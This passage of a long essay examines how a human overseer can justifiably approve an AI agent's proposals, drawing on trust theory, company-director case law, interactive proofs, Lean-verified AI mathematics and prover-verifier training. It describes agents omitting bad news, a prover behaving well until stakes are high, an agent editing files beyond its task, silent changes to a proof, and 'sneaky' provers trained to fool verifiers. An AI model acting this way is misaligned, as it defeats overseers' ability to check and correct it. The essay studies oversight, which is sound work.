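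An overseer who defers to the AI also cannot always get better results by using her own judgment instead. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* lowered their accuracy by overruling the AI. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. They also point out that if an AI system never made mistakes at a task, a person who simply deferred to it could still be part of a reliable process. But all the reliability would then come from the AI.

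A defender of trust could argue, with some justification, that approval was never meant to add evidence. The manager has the authority to change the schedule and the agent does not, so her approval is necessary even if nobody learns anything new about the schedule from it. She may also have good reasons to trust this agent, and would have refused the same proposal from one with a worse record. She is then approving the proposal without evaluating it, because she has decided to trust the agent, and she could have decided that before she saw any proposal.

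### Trusting an agent with a class of actions

That suggests making the decision openly and in advance. Baier thinks of trust as entrusting someone with the care of a particular thing and some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter may decide a good deal about a child's evening, but if she repaints the nursery, she exceeds what the parents entrusted to her, even if she means well. The manager could likewise let the agent adjust pumping times within fixed pressure limits but give it no discretion over chemicals.

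Advance permission of this kind can rest on evidence about the whole class. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts evaluate a sample of an AI system's answers. The organization then uses their evaluations to choose a rule for which answers the system may release without review. It sets a limit on the error rate among released answers, say 1%, and an acceptable chance, say 5%, that the error rate under the rule exceeds that limit. The organization's decision adds a check, because bad results would have led it to refuse permission or choose a stricter rule.

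This answers the redundancy objection, but it leaves the individual prompts with no purpose. If the manager has good grounds to trust the agent with routine pumping, asking her to approve each change wastes her time and trains her to click yes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organizations to sort actions into those that need review beforehand, those that need it afterwards and those that need none. Trust is a good basis for the last two groups but a poor one for approving a new dosing schedule, because the manager has no large sample of similar cases and one bad case could do great harm.

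### Relying on third parties

The manager could instead ask an engineer whether to believe the agent, much as a patient asks her doctor to recommend a cardiologist. Hardwig says that this only extends a person's dependence on experts. He is right, but asking the engineer changes what the manager's approval depends on. If the engineer would have objected to a bad schedule, and the manager would have listened, then her approval depends on the schedule's contents, although she judged none of them herself. Company law has rules for when directors may rely on experts in this way.

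However, the engineer needs to look at something other than the agent's summary. If he only read the same message and found it plausible, the manager has two opinions based on the same source. A second AI system may be no more independent, since two models trained on similar data could make the same mistake about phosphate and lead.

### Withdrawing trust when something looks wrong

Trust can also be conditional. Hardwig allows a layperson to stop deferring to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Similarly, an overseer might approve an agent's proposals by default but refuse when its figures contradict each other, when it asks for access it has never needed before, or when she learns that the developer has just replaced the model. Her approval would add some protection as long as harmful proposals tend to come with these warning signs.

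How much her approval adds depends on whether she notices warning signs. Hardwig concedes that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious frauds. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got no feedback relied on an assistant that had always been wrong as much as on one that had always been right. And if the signs appear only in the agent's own messages, she will miss them when the agent leaves out bad news.

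So the manager should look for warning signs that reach her some other way. She could reasonably approve the pumping on trust, because a pressure gauge on the hillside would show within a day or two of hot weather if the agent had been too optimistic. She could then withdraw that trust and go back to the old schedule. For the dosing, she would need someone to test the water before the new schedule reached every home, because lead has no taste or smell and people might drink it for months before a routine test found it.

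## How company directors approve what they have not worked out themselves

Company directors regularly approve mergers, accounts and large contracts, often in a meeting of an hour or two. They depend on the people who prepared them, who know the details far better than they do. If the directors decide badly, shareholders bear most of the loss. When shareholders sue, a court must decide whether the directors did enough before they voted. Many of these cases are heard in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. *The Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court in American Corporate Law* (Thompson, 2025) dates the court's dominance to a handful of decisions in the mid-1980s, including one about a hurried sale.

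### The business judgment rule

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) describes the business judgment rule as a presumption that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who challenge a decision must rebut this presumption before the court will consider whether the decision was good.

Directors count as informed if, before deciding, they learned all the material information reasonably available to them. But a court finds against them only if they were grossly negligent, so a board can miss something that a more careful board would have found and still be protected by the business judgment rule. According to *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025), directors may also weigh the cost of gathering more information against its value, although courts will review how they did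 so.

Australia has a similar rule in statute. McCullough Robertson's *Directors checked their duties twice* (2025) lists the rule's four conditions, one of which is that directors inform themselves about the subject of the decision.

### The sale of Trans Union

Jerome Van Gorkom was chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, which leased railcars. The company produced plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use up its tax credits, and in 1980 he began to think about selling it.

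Van Gorkom's price came from a calculation about debt. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, had made a rough study of a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows most of the price and repays the loans from the company's earnings. He found that $50 a share would be very easy to finance and $60 very difficult. Neither figure was an estimate of the company's value. Van Gorkom picked $55, had the company's controller work out how much of the debt a buyer could repay in five years, and proposed the deal to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to the price and demanded an answer within three days.

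Van Gorkom summoned the board for noon on Saturday, 20 September, without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for 20 minutes and did not say that he had proposed the price himself or how he had arrived at it. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. Romans told the directors that $55 was at the low end of the fair price range, but that his studies were not a valuation. After about two hours, they approved the sale of the company for roughly $690 million. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

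The company's senior managers were furious, and some threatened to resign. Van Gorkom asked Pritzker for advice, and Pritzker suggested changing the agreement so that Trans Union could look for better offers. On 8 October the board approved this change before anyone had written it down. Van Gorkom later signed the written version without going back to the board. It left the directors with less freedom than before, because Trans Union could get out of the deal only if it had completed a better one or signed a definitive agreement for one.

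A shareholder, Alden Smith, sued. The trial judge ruled for the directors, but in January 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision, 3 to 2. It held that the directors had been grossly negligent and owed the shareholders whatever the company had been worth above $55 a share.

### What the majority faulted

The majority faulted the directors mainly for what they had failed to ask. Smith did not accuse them of dishonesty, and the court did not find that $55 was too low. No director asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, asked to see his study, or asked whether his department could value the company in the remaining 36 hours. The majority thought that, if asked, he would have said that the study was only about financing and that senior managers considered the offer inadequate.

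The directors replied that $55 was 48% above the last closing price of the shares. But they had believed for years that the market undervalued the company, so the market price was a poor basis for deciding whether $55 was enough.

The court did not require directors to value a company themselves or hire an investment bank to do it. In a footnote, it added that a board need not read every contract word for word, as long as credible evidence from the time shows that the directors knew what they were doing.

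By January 1981, the directors had learned most of what they had missed, and they voted for the sale again. The second vote did not cure the first, because by then they could not withdraw without risking a lawsuit from Pritzker, much like the overseer whose agent has already moved half of the customer records. The shareholders' vote in favor did not cure it either, because the company had not told them all the material facts. Agency law also requires knowledge of the material facts for ratification.

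### The dissenters' case

Justice McNeilly thought the majority had ignored the directors' experience. The five inside directors had worked at Trans Union for a combined 116 years. Four of the five outside directors had run large companies, and one of those four had been involved in more than 30 takeovers. The board had also reviewed a five-year forecast in July and an outside consultant's study of every subsidiary in August. McNeilly concluded that people who knew the company this well could make an informed judgment on the spot.

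He also pointed out that Trans Union's investment bank, which stood to earn a large fee if it found a better buyer, then drew up a list of more than 150 companies, and none made a firm offer above $55. Justice Christie also dissented, in a single paragraph.

McNeilly is right that a short meeting proves little by itself, since someone who has studied a company for ten years may need only a few minutes to judge an offer for it. But the directors could not have known from their experience of the company that the $55 came from a calculation about loans. That fact was specific to this deal, and they could have learned it by asking one question. Similarly, the water company's manager cannot know from her years of experience with the network which assumptions about lead went into the agent's simulation.

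The search for other buyers is harder to assess. One investment firm offered $60 a share and withdrew within hours. General Electric's finance arm was prepared to pay $2 to $5 more than Pritzker but needed time that he refused to give. The search also came after the vote, so even if it had shown that $55 was a fair price, it could not have shown that the directors had good reason to accept that price on 20 September.

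### Relying on experts under section 141(e)

The directors also argued that they had relied on Van Gorkom and Romans. Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. The current version also protects directors who rely on anyone else, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

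In effect, this is a law of warranted trust. Its conditions concern the expert and the director's reasons for believing the expert, so a director can meet them without following the expert's reasoning. For example, directors may rely on an actuary's statement that the company's pension fund is sound even if they can't understand the actuary's model. The law is less demanding than calibrated trust because it doesn't require anyone to have measured how often the actuary is right.

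CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls good faith the most important and the trickiest of these conditions. *Van Gorkom* gives some idea of what it excludes. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance" and must bear on the decision at hand. Van Gorkom's talk did not meet that standard because he was describing an agreement he had never read. Romans knew his subject, which was how to finance a purchase, but the board was deciding whether the price was fair. So directors need to know whether their adviser has examined what the advice is about, and whether the advice answers the question they are voting on.

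### Why directors rarely pay

In 1986, Delaware's legislature let companies remove most of the financial risk that *Van Gorkom* had created for directors. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code, a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care, but not for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. If a board with such a charter repeated the Trans Union meeting today, its members would probably owe no damages. The State of Delaware says the purpose is to encourage creative management and good-faith risk-taking for the benefit of shareholders.

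Shareholders who want damages therefore usually have to show something worse than carelessness. They can bring a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 decision, which alleges that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about the company's risks. Such claims rarely reach trial. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page reports that an $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers did so in July 2025, perhaps the first *Caremark* claim involving a public company director to go that far.

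This reluctance to make directors pay is weak evidence of whether they made an informed decision. A charter clause frees them from damages but not from the duty itself. When a court dismisses a claim because of such a clause, it has not found that the directors knew what they were approving.

### The Centro accounts

The Federal Court of Australia was more demanding in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), a case about the 2007 accounts of Centro, a property group. One part of the group had reported about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term, and had not disclosed that it had guaranteed about US$1.75 billion of another company's short-term debts. Another part had misclassified a further $500 million. The directors approved the accounts without noticing these errors.

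The directors argued that they had relied on management and the auditors. An experienced auditor testified in their defence that it would be "rare indeed" for non-executive directors to spot a failure to follow accounting policies. Justice Middleton accepted that the directors were intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that each had breached his duty. The law gave directors the specific task of approving the accounts, so they had to read and understand the accounts themselves. They could have others prepare the accounts, but could not rely on anyone's advice in place of their own attention, however competent the adviser.

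Middleton required a fairly modest understanding from the directors. They had to know that a "current" liability is generally one that falls due within 12 months, and to compare the accounts with what they knew, or should have known, about the company's debts. He did not consider these ideas complicated. The directors did not have to check the bookkeeping or verify figures outside their own knowledge. Clayton Utz's *ASIC v Godfrey*, a law firm's note on a later case, says the Centro ruling established that directors need some financial literacy but left the level uncertain.

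Trans Union's directors lacked a fact they could have learned by asking. Centro's directors failed to notice that the accounts contradicted facts they already knew or should have known. The water company's manager could make either mistake, so she should ask where the figure for lead came from and compare what the agent tells her about the hillside with what she already knows about the tank there.

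### Judging the process

In both cases, the judges mostly looked at whether the directors had read the documents, asked questions and given the matter enough attention. They did not try to measure how deeply the directors understood the business. Middleton made understanding a duty, but he inferred its absence from errors that a careful reader would have caught.

Courts have practical reasons for this. Minutes and witnesses can show what happened at a meeting, but it is hard to establish years later what a director understood. Judges also know how the decision turned out, which can make a reasonable risk look foolish.

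The danger is that boards learn to produce evidence of careful thought without doing the thinking. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, worry that oversight of AI could become what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", with documents taking the place of judgment.

It would be more informative to ask whether the board's questions could have uncovered bad news, and whether that news would have changed the board's vote. The questions the majority wanted Trans Union's directors to ask could have uncovered bad news, because Romans had some and would probably have shared it. We can't know whether the board would then have rejected Pritzker's offer.

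### Whether a board may rely on an AI system

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

The wording of the reliance rules is an obstacle to directors relying on AI. Section 141(e) covers officers, employees, committees and "any other person". An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, argues that an AI system is not a person who can exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility, so a board has to rely on the people who use the system and validate its results. *Directors and AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Nyasulu and Olivier, 2025) similarly argues that directors in South Africa may use AI to process information but may not rely on its advice under the Companies Act.

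By Better Boards' account, Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, thinks the raw output of an AI system falls outside Australia's reliance rule, which also requires directors to assess the advice independently. Directors would struggle to make that assessment if the system's workings were obscure. In the published version of his May 2026 lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026) finds it deeply alarming that even the designers apparently do not understand much of the technology.

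A company could try to get around the wording by having an officer adopt the AI's analysis and present it to the board. *Van Gorkom* suggests that this works only if the officer can vouch for what she presents. If the water company's manager recommended the new schedule, her directors could reasonably rely on her about the hillside pressure, because she knows the tank. But she would only be repeating the agent's message about lead, much as Van Gorkom described an agreement he hadn't read. The directors would need to hear about lead from someone who had tested the water or validated that part of the simulation.

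Legal writers disagree about how much directors themselves must understand. Pierluigi Matera, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), says that *Caremark* requires directors to make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise a machine-learning system with its opacity and limits in mind, but not to understand the model's internal mechanics. Montagnani and Passador are more demanding. They think courts should defer to directors only if AI informs human judgment without replacing it, and they doubt that deference makes sense when directors neither understand nor supervise the system. They also compare AI vendors to financial advisers with a conflict of interest, whom Delaware courts expect boards to question.

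Matera's position fits the existing law better, since section 141(e) never required directors to understand an actuary's methods. But the system has to be validated for the decision at hand. Proven accuracy about pumping costs does not make it a reliable source on lead, just as Romans was not a reliable source on the value of Trans Union.

Helleringer and Möslein think that boards may eventually have a duty to use AI, because a decision made without it may no longer count as reasonably informed. Directors could then have to consult a source that the law does not allow them to rely on. Similarly, a director may need to read the newspapers to stay informed, but she can't defend a merger by saying that a newspaper recommended it. Helleringer and Möslein also warn that AI predictions are of little use when there is no relevant past data, and that people tend to accept AI advice wholesale, especially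 on questions with many numbers.

### Where the comparison with directors fails

Even if legislators added AI systems to the list in section 141(e), an AI agent would differ from a human expert in ways that matter to the person relying on it.

Directors can question their experts, and the manager can question an agent at any hour for as long as she likes. Human experts, like agents, don't always volunteer bad news. On the morning of the board meeting, Romans told his fellow managers that the price was too low, but he gave the directors a much milder opinion. Romans knew why he had made his study, though, and could have told the directors, whereas an agent's account of how it reached a result may be wrong. Asking the agent again does not provide a second source.

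Experts can also be sued. An accountant who signs off on false figures may lose clients, her license or a lot of money, which gives directors some reason to trust her even when they cannot follow her work. An agent has no money or license to lose. Its developer has money to lose, but has usually never seen the schedule that the manager is about to approve. If the law fully protected directors who relied on an agent, shareholders who lost money could not recover it from the directors or the agent, only from the developer, if they had a claim against it.

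The risk also falls on different people. The business judgment rule lets directors take chances with money that shareholders chose to invest. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies and sell their shares if they dislike how the board runs the company. The residents who drink the company's water are not investors, and most cannot switch to another supplier. A rule that excuses everything short of gross negligence may be reasonable for a decision about the 8% saving, but it is too lenient for a decision about lead.

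## Checking a claim without understanding why it is true

The water company's manager doesn't know the chemistry behind the agent's claim about lead, and she has little evidence of how reliable the agent is on that subject. She could still check the claim, or have someone check it. Some checks are conclusive even if the person doing the check doesn't know why the claim is true.

Showing that 8,051 is not a prime number by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 23 attempts, but checking the equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a claim quick to check, however long the evidence took to find. Whoever found them may have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The person checking doesn't need to know this trick or trust whoever used it, because a wrong pair of factors would give a product other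 than 8,051.

Many claims have no known short certificate, but a person who cannot check such a claim by reading may be able to check it by asking questions.

### Interactive proofs

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described proofs that take the form of a conversation. A prover, who may be far more capable than the verifier, tries to convince her that a claim is true. She asks questions that she chooses partly at random. The conversation is an interactive proof if it has two properties:

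- completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier;
- soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince her except with a small probability, however clever he is.

Suppose the verifier is color-blind and has two balls that look the same to her. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. They can settle it like this:

1. The verifier holds one ball in each hand and lets the prover look at them.
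2. She puts her hands behind her back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls.
3. She shows him the balls again, and he tells her whether she swapped them.

If the colors differ, he is right every time. If they are the same, nothing he sees depends on the coin, so he is right half the time whatever he tries. A false claim therefore passes all k rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

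That is the chance that a false claim passes the test. How sure she should be afterwards also depends on how plausible she found the claim before the test. If she gave it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the odds were 999 to 1 against it. Twenty correct answers would change them to about 1,050 to 1 in its favor.

A clean record protects much less against a prover who behaves well until the stakes are high. The color test still works against him because it relies on the verifier's coin flips rather than on his past behavior. But the flips must stay secret, and the balls must be alike in every way except color. If one ball had a scratch, he could pass the test with two red balls. The test shows only that he can tell the balls apart, so the verifier has to rule out ways he might do it other than by color.

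The same idea works for a mathematical claim. Two diagrams of the same pipe network can look different because their junctions are placed and numbered differently. To check a prover's claim that two diagrams show different networks, the verifier secretly picks one, redraws and renumbers it at random, and asks the prover which it was. If both diagrams show the same network, the prover can only guess.

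### How far a weak verifier can reach

The central result about interactive proofs is IP = PSPACE, which *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can demonstrate a "yes" to a verifier who has a reasonable amount of time. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. "Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

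For many board games, the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win on a board of any given size is in PSPACE. Checking every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but a strong enough prover could convince an ordinary computer of the answer in an exchange of manageable length.

The method turns the question into arithmetic. In a simplified version, the prover claims to know what a formula adds up to over every setting of 30 on-off switches, which is more than a billion settings. In each round:

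1. He sends a short formula for how the total depends on one switch.
2. The verifier checks that this formula agrees with his previous claim.
3. She replaces the switch with a random number from a huge range, and he has to defend the value his formula gives there.

If the prover's previous claim was false, any formula that agrees with it is also false. But a false short formula matches the true one at only a few numbers, so at a random number it almost certainly gives a false value, which becomes his next claim. After 30 rounds every switch has a number, and the verifier checks his last claim by computing one value of the original formula herself. If he started with a false total, he will almost certainly fail this check.

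A related technique, the probabilistically checkable proof, lets a verifier check a long written proof by reading only a few places in it. These results don't establish whether any real prover has enough computing power to do its part, and they apply only to precisely stated questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also described proofs that convince the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In the game with the balls, if the claim is true, a verifier who follows the rules already knows what the prover will answer, because she knows whether she swapped the balls. She becomes sure that the colors differ but does not know which ball is red.

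A verifier who assumes that the claim is true can, without the prover's help, toss a coin, write down the answer the prover would give, and repeat. The result looks exactly like a record of a real conversation with the prover, so the real conversation cannot have taught her anything beyond the truth of the claim. A proof is zero-knowledge if this holds for every verifier, including those who break the rules to learn extra facts. Such proofs are useful when the prover has a secret to protect, such as when he wants to show that he knows a password without revealing it.

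The record of the ball game won't convince anyone else, because she could have made it up. An outsider would have to trust that the coin tosses were secret and random. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 again years later, so an overseer who may have to justify her approval to others would do better with a certificate.

These proofs show that a person can be fully justified in believing a claim without understanding why it is true or trusting whoever makes it. The color-blind verifier could not say what makes one ball red or predict whether another pair would differ. She can still have a good reason for her decision if it depends only on whether these two balls differ.

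Someone who thinks approval requires understanding could correctly point out that the verifier understands why the test works. If she didn't, she would be relying on someone who did. But understanding the test takes only a grasp of coin tosses, and it is the same for every pair of balls. She doesn't need to know more about color as the prover's knowledge grows.

She also learns only a very narrow fact. If one ball fades in the sun, she can't tell when the claim stops being true. A zero-knowledge proof that lead will stay under the legal limit would hide whether the lead level will be a tenth of the limit or just below it. A manager might reasonably expect to be told which, so an agent could prove the claim and still withhold a fact that matters to her decision.

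### Proofs that a computer has checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood hardly any of the proofs yet. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked on the conjecture for years and thought the proof read like the work of someone "on psychedelics".

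About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a proof assistant, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the program. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, which is in effect a very long certificate. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules.

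OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. None of the three had Lean code. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that, by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. This record is still short, and the way Lean checks proofs is better evidence, because its kernel rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign.

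The title refers to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to produce the proof, which is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random data with vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. Four of those experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), had already published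 *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition in four main steps that accepts weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer.

So Aaronson relied on a check and on trust, while the experts understood the result. Their understanding adds fairly little to the certificate as evidence of whether the conjecture is true, but much more for anyone who wants to use the ideas on another problem.

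### What a person still has to understand

People can believe a theorem without following its proof if the proof has been checked, but they still need to know what the theorem means. Soon after the Aaronson–Ambainis announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the result rules out only one type of quantum advantage, and that he and Ambainis had already conjectured that this type did not exist.

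A subtler problem is that the theorem in the code may differ from the one people have in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's "natural numbers" include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the false version.

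A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. In a landscape, this means that some point is at least as high as every other point. Swapping two phrases in the code changes the claim to "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed the real theorem.

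A formal proof sometimes proves a different statement from the one a reader wants to check. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that its system sometimes produced valid proofs of weaker statements than intended, for instance by assuming something the theorem was supposed to derive.

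Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library. For the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, the definitions that matter take about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that its author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully, and it treats the fact that an AI system proved the statement as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one of the groups on the list were wrong, the real group would be missing and the theorem would probably be false. But this reasoning only catches mistakes that make a theorem harder to prove, so it would miss a definition that left out the difficult cases.

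AI systems can help with this reading but are not yet dependable. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on whether each of 197 pieces of Lean code matched the mathematics it was meant to express. The best model was right 82.7% of the time. Another AI model supplied most of the reference answers and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the true accuracy could be somewhat different. The task is at least smaller than reading a proof. The paper mentions a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 pieces of code, but a person needs to read only 14 of them to know what the theorem means.

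A second, independent formal statement of a claim helps guard against errors in the first. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a LessWrong post, relied on an AI-written proof too ugly to write out in prose. Another user had already formalized the same conjecture without seeing the post's version. A proof of the second version followed from the first with a little extra code, which made it much less likely that either person had stated the conjecture wrongly.

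### Whether the checker works

Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 a researcher published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of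 an unrelated bug there. The Lean team published a fix one hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

The false proof needed a separate bug in each checker, which is a good argument for using several. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announced four more in October. A Claude model wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. So people still have to accept something without proof, as Durán and Formanek found with simulations, but it is small and many people have examined it.

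In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted. That is reassuring about current agents, but soundness has to hold even against provers who would try.

### The explanation may differ from the proof

AI systems often supply a readable explanation with a checked proof, but the check may not cover the explanation. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem about the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, with a written proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to turn the written argument into Lean, it corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof, while the written argument remained wrong.

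Bastounis and colleagues found milder differences between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written proof relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

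This matters to an overseer who wants to understand a claim as well as check it. Suppose the manager received a proven claim that pressure will stay adequate in a normal summer, along with an explanation of how the hillside tank fills. She could rely on the claim, but if she used the explanation to predict what would happen in a heatwave, she would be relying on something nobody had checked.

### What mathematicians miss in a proof nobody understands

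William Thurston's 1994 paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* argues that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding, and that producing theorems is only part of this. Thurston discusses the first proof of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. The proof depended on a massive computer calculation and was very controversial. Thurston thought few people doubted it, but they wanted to understand why four colors were enough, and they could not learn this from the calculation.

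*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (Srivastava, 2026) applies this view to AI proofs. The human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly because it showed the power of a set of ideas called modularity, which now organizes much of number theory. An opaque machine proof in 1990 would have settled whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians would have had to find those ideas some other way. Aaronson similarly thinks that, with the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

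Thurston's point is about the purpose of mathematics, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to doubt a checked theorem. An overseer usually has a narrower aim than a mathematician, since she needs to know whether something is true before she decides. However, Srivastava also points out that people can't use a theorem unless they know what its conditions mean and when they hold. A proof that pressure will stay adequate "if daily demand stays below 40 million liters" would be useless to a manager who didn't know whether demand was likely to exceed that.

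### Actions without a formal statement

Part of the manager's problem could be stated mathematically. An agent might prove that, in the simulation, lead at every tap stays under the legal limit for any water temperature between 2 and 25 degrees. An independent program could check the proof, and the manager wouldn't need to understand how the proof works. But the theorem would apply only to the simulation, and someone would have to measure the water to find out whether the simulation matches the pipes.

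Software agents' actions are easier to check because they take place inside a computer. A developer can write an exact rule that a command must not change any file outside one folder, and a program can enforce it. An exact rule that the command must do what the user wanted is much harder to write. The practitioner whose agent edited other projects in the workspace had never written down that he wanted only one project changed.

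For most proposed actions, nobody has written "this is acceptable" as a formal statement that a prover could work on. The water company could write down limits for lead, pressure and cost, and have a program test every schedule against them. A schedule could meet every limit and still be bad, for example by leaving a dialysis patient on the hillside without enough water on the hottest evening of the year.

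## Training AI systems to give answers that people can check

Most claims an agent makes to its overseer will come with an explanation in ordinary language instead of a formal proof, and a clever explanation can make a false claim as convincing as a true one. Researchers have tried to train AI systems to argue in ways that let a less capable reader tell true claims from false ones. They borrow the prover and the verifier from interactive proofs, but here the verifier is a person or a small AI model that uses judgment instead of exact rules, so completeness and soundness hold only approximately.

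### Right answers that are hard to read

A language model can learn math by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts each problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the right final answer. This process doesn't reward clear writing. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model this way on grade-school word problems. The model became good at them, but it began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a check would have been most useful.

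### The prover-verifier game

Cem Anil and colleagues had suggested a remedy in 2021. They set up a game in which a prover learns to convince a verifier while the verifier learns not to be fooled, and tried it on small yes-or-no tasks. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to word problems with known answers. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A small verifier studies a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
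2. A much larger prover attempts a separate set of problems. Its instructions tell it at random to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's study material, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

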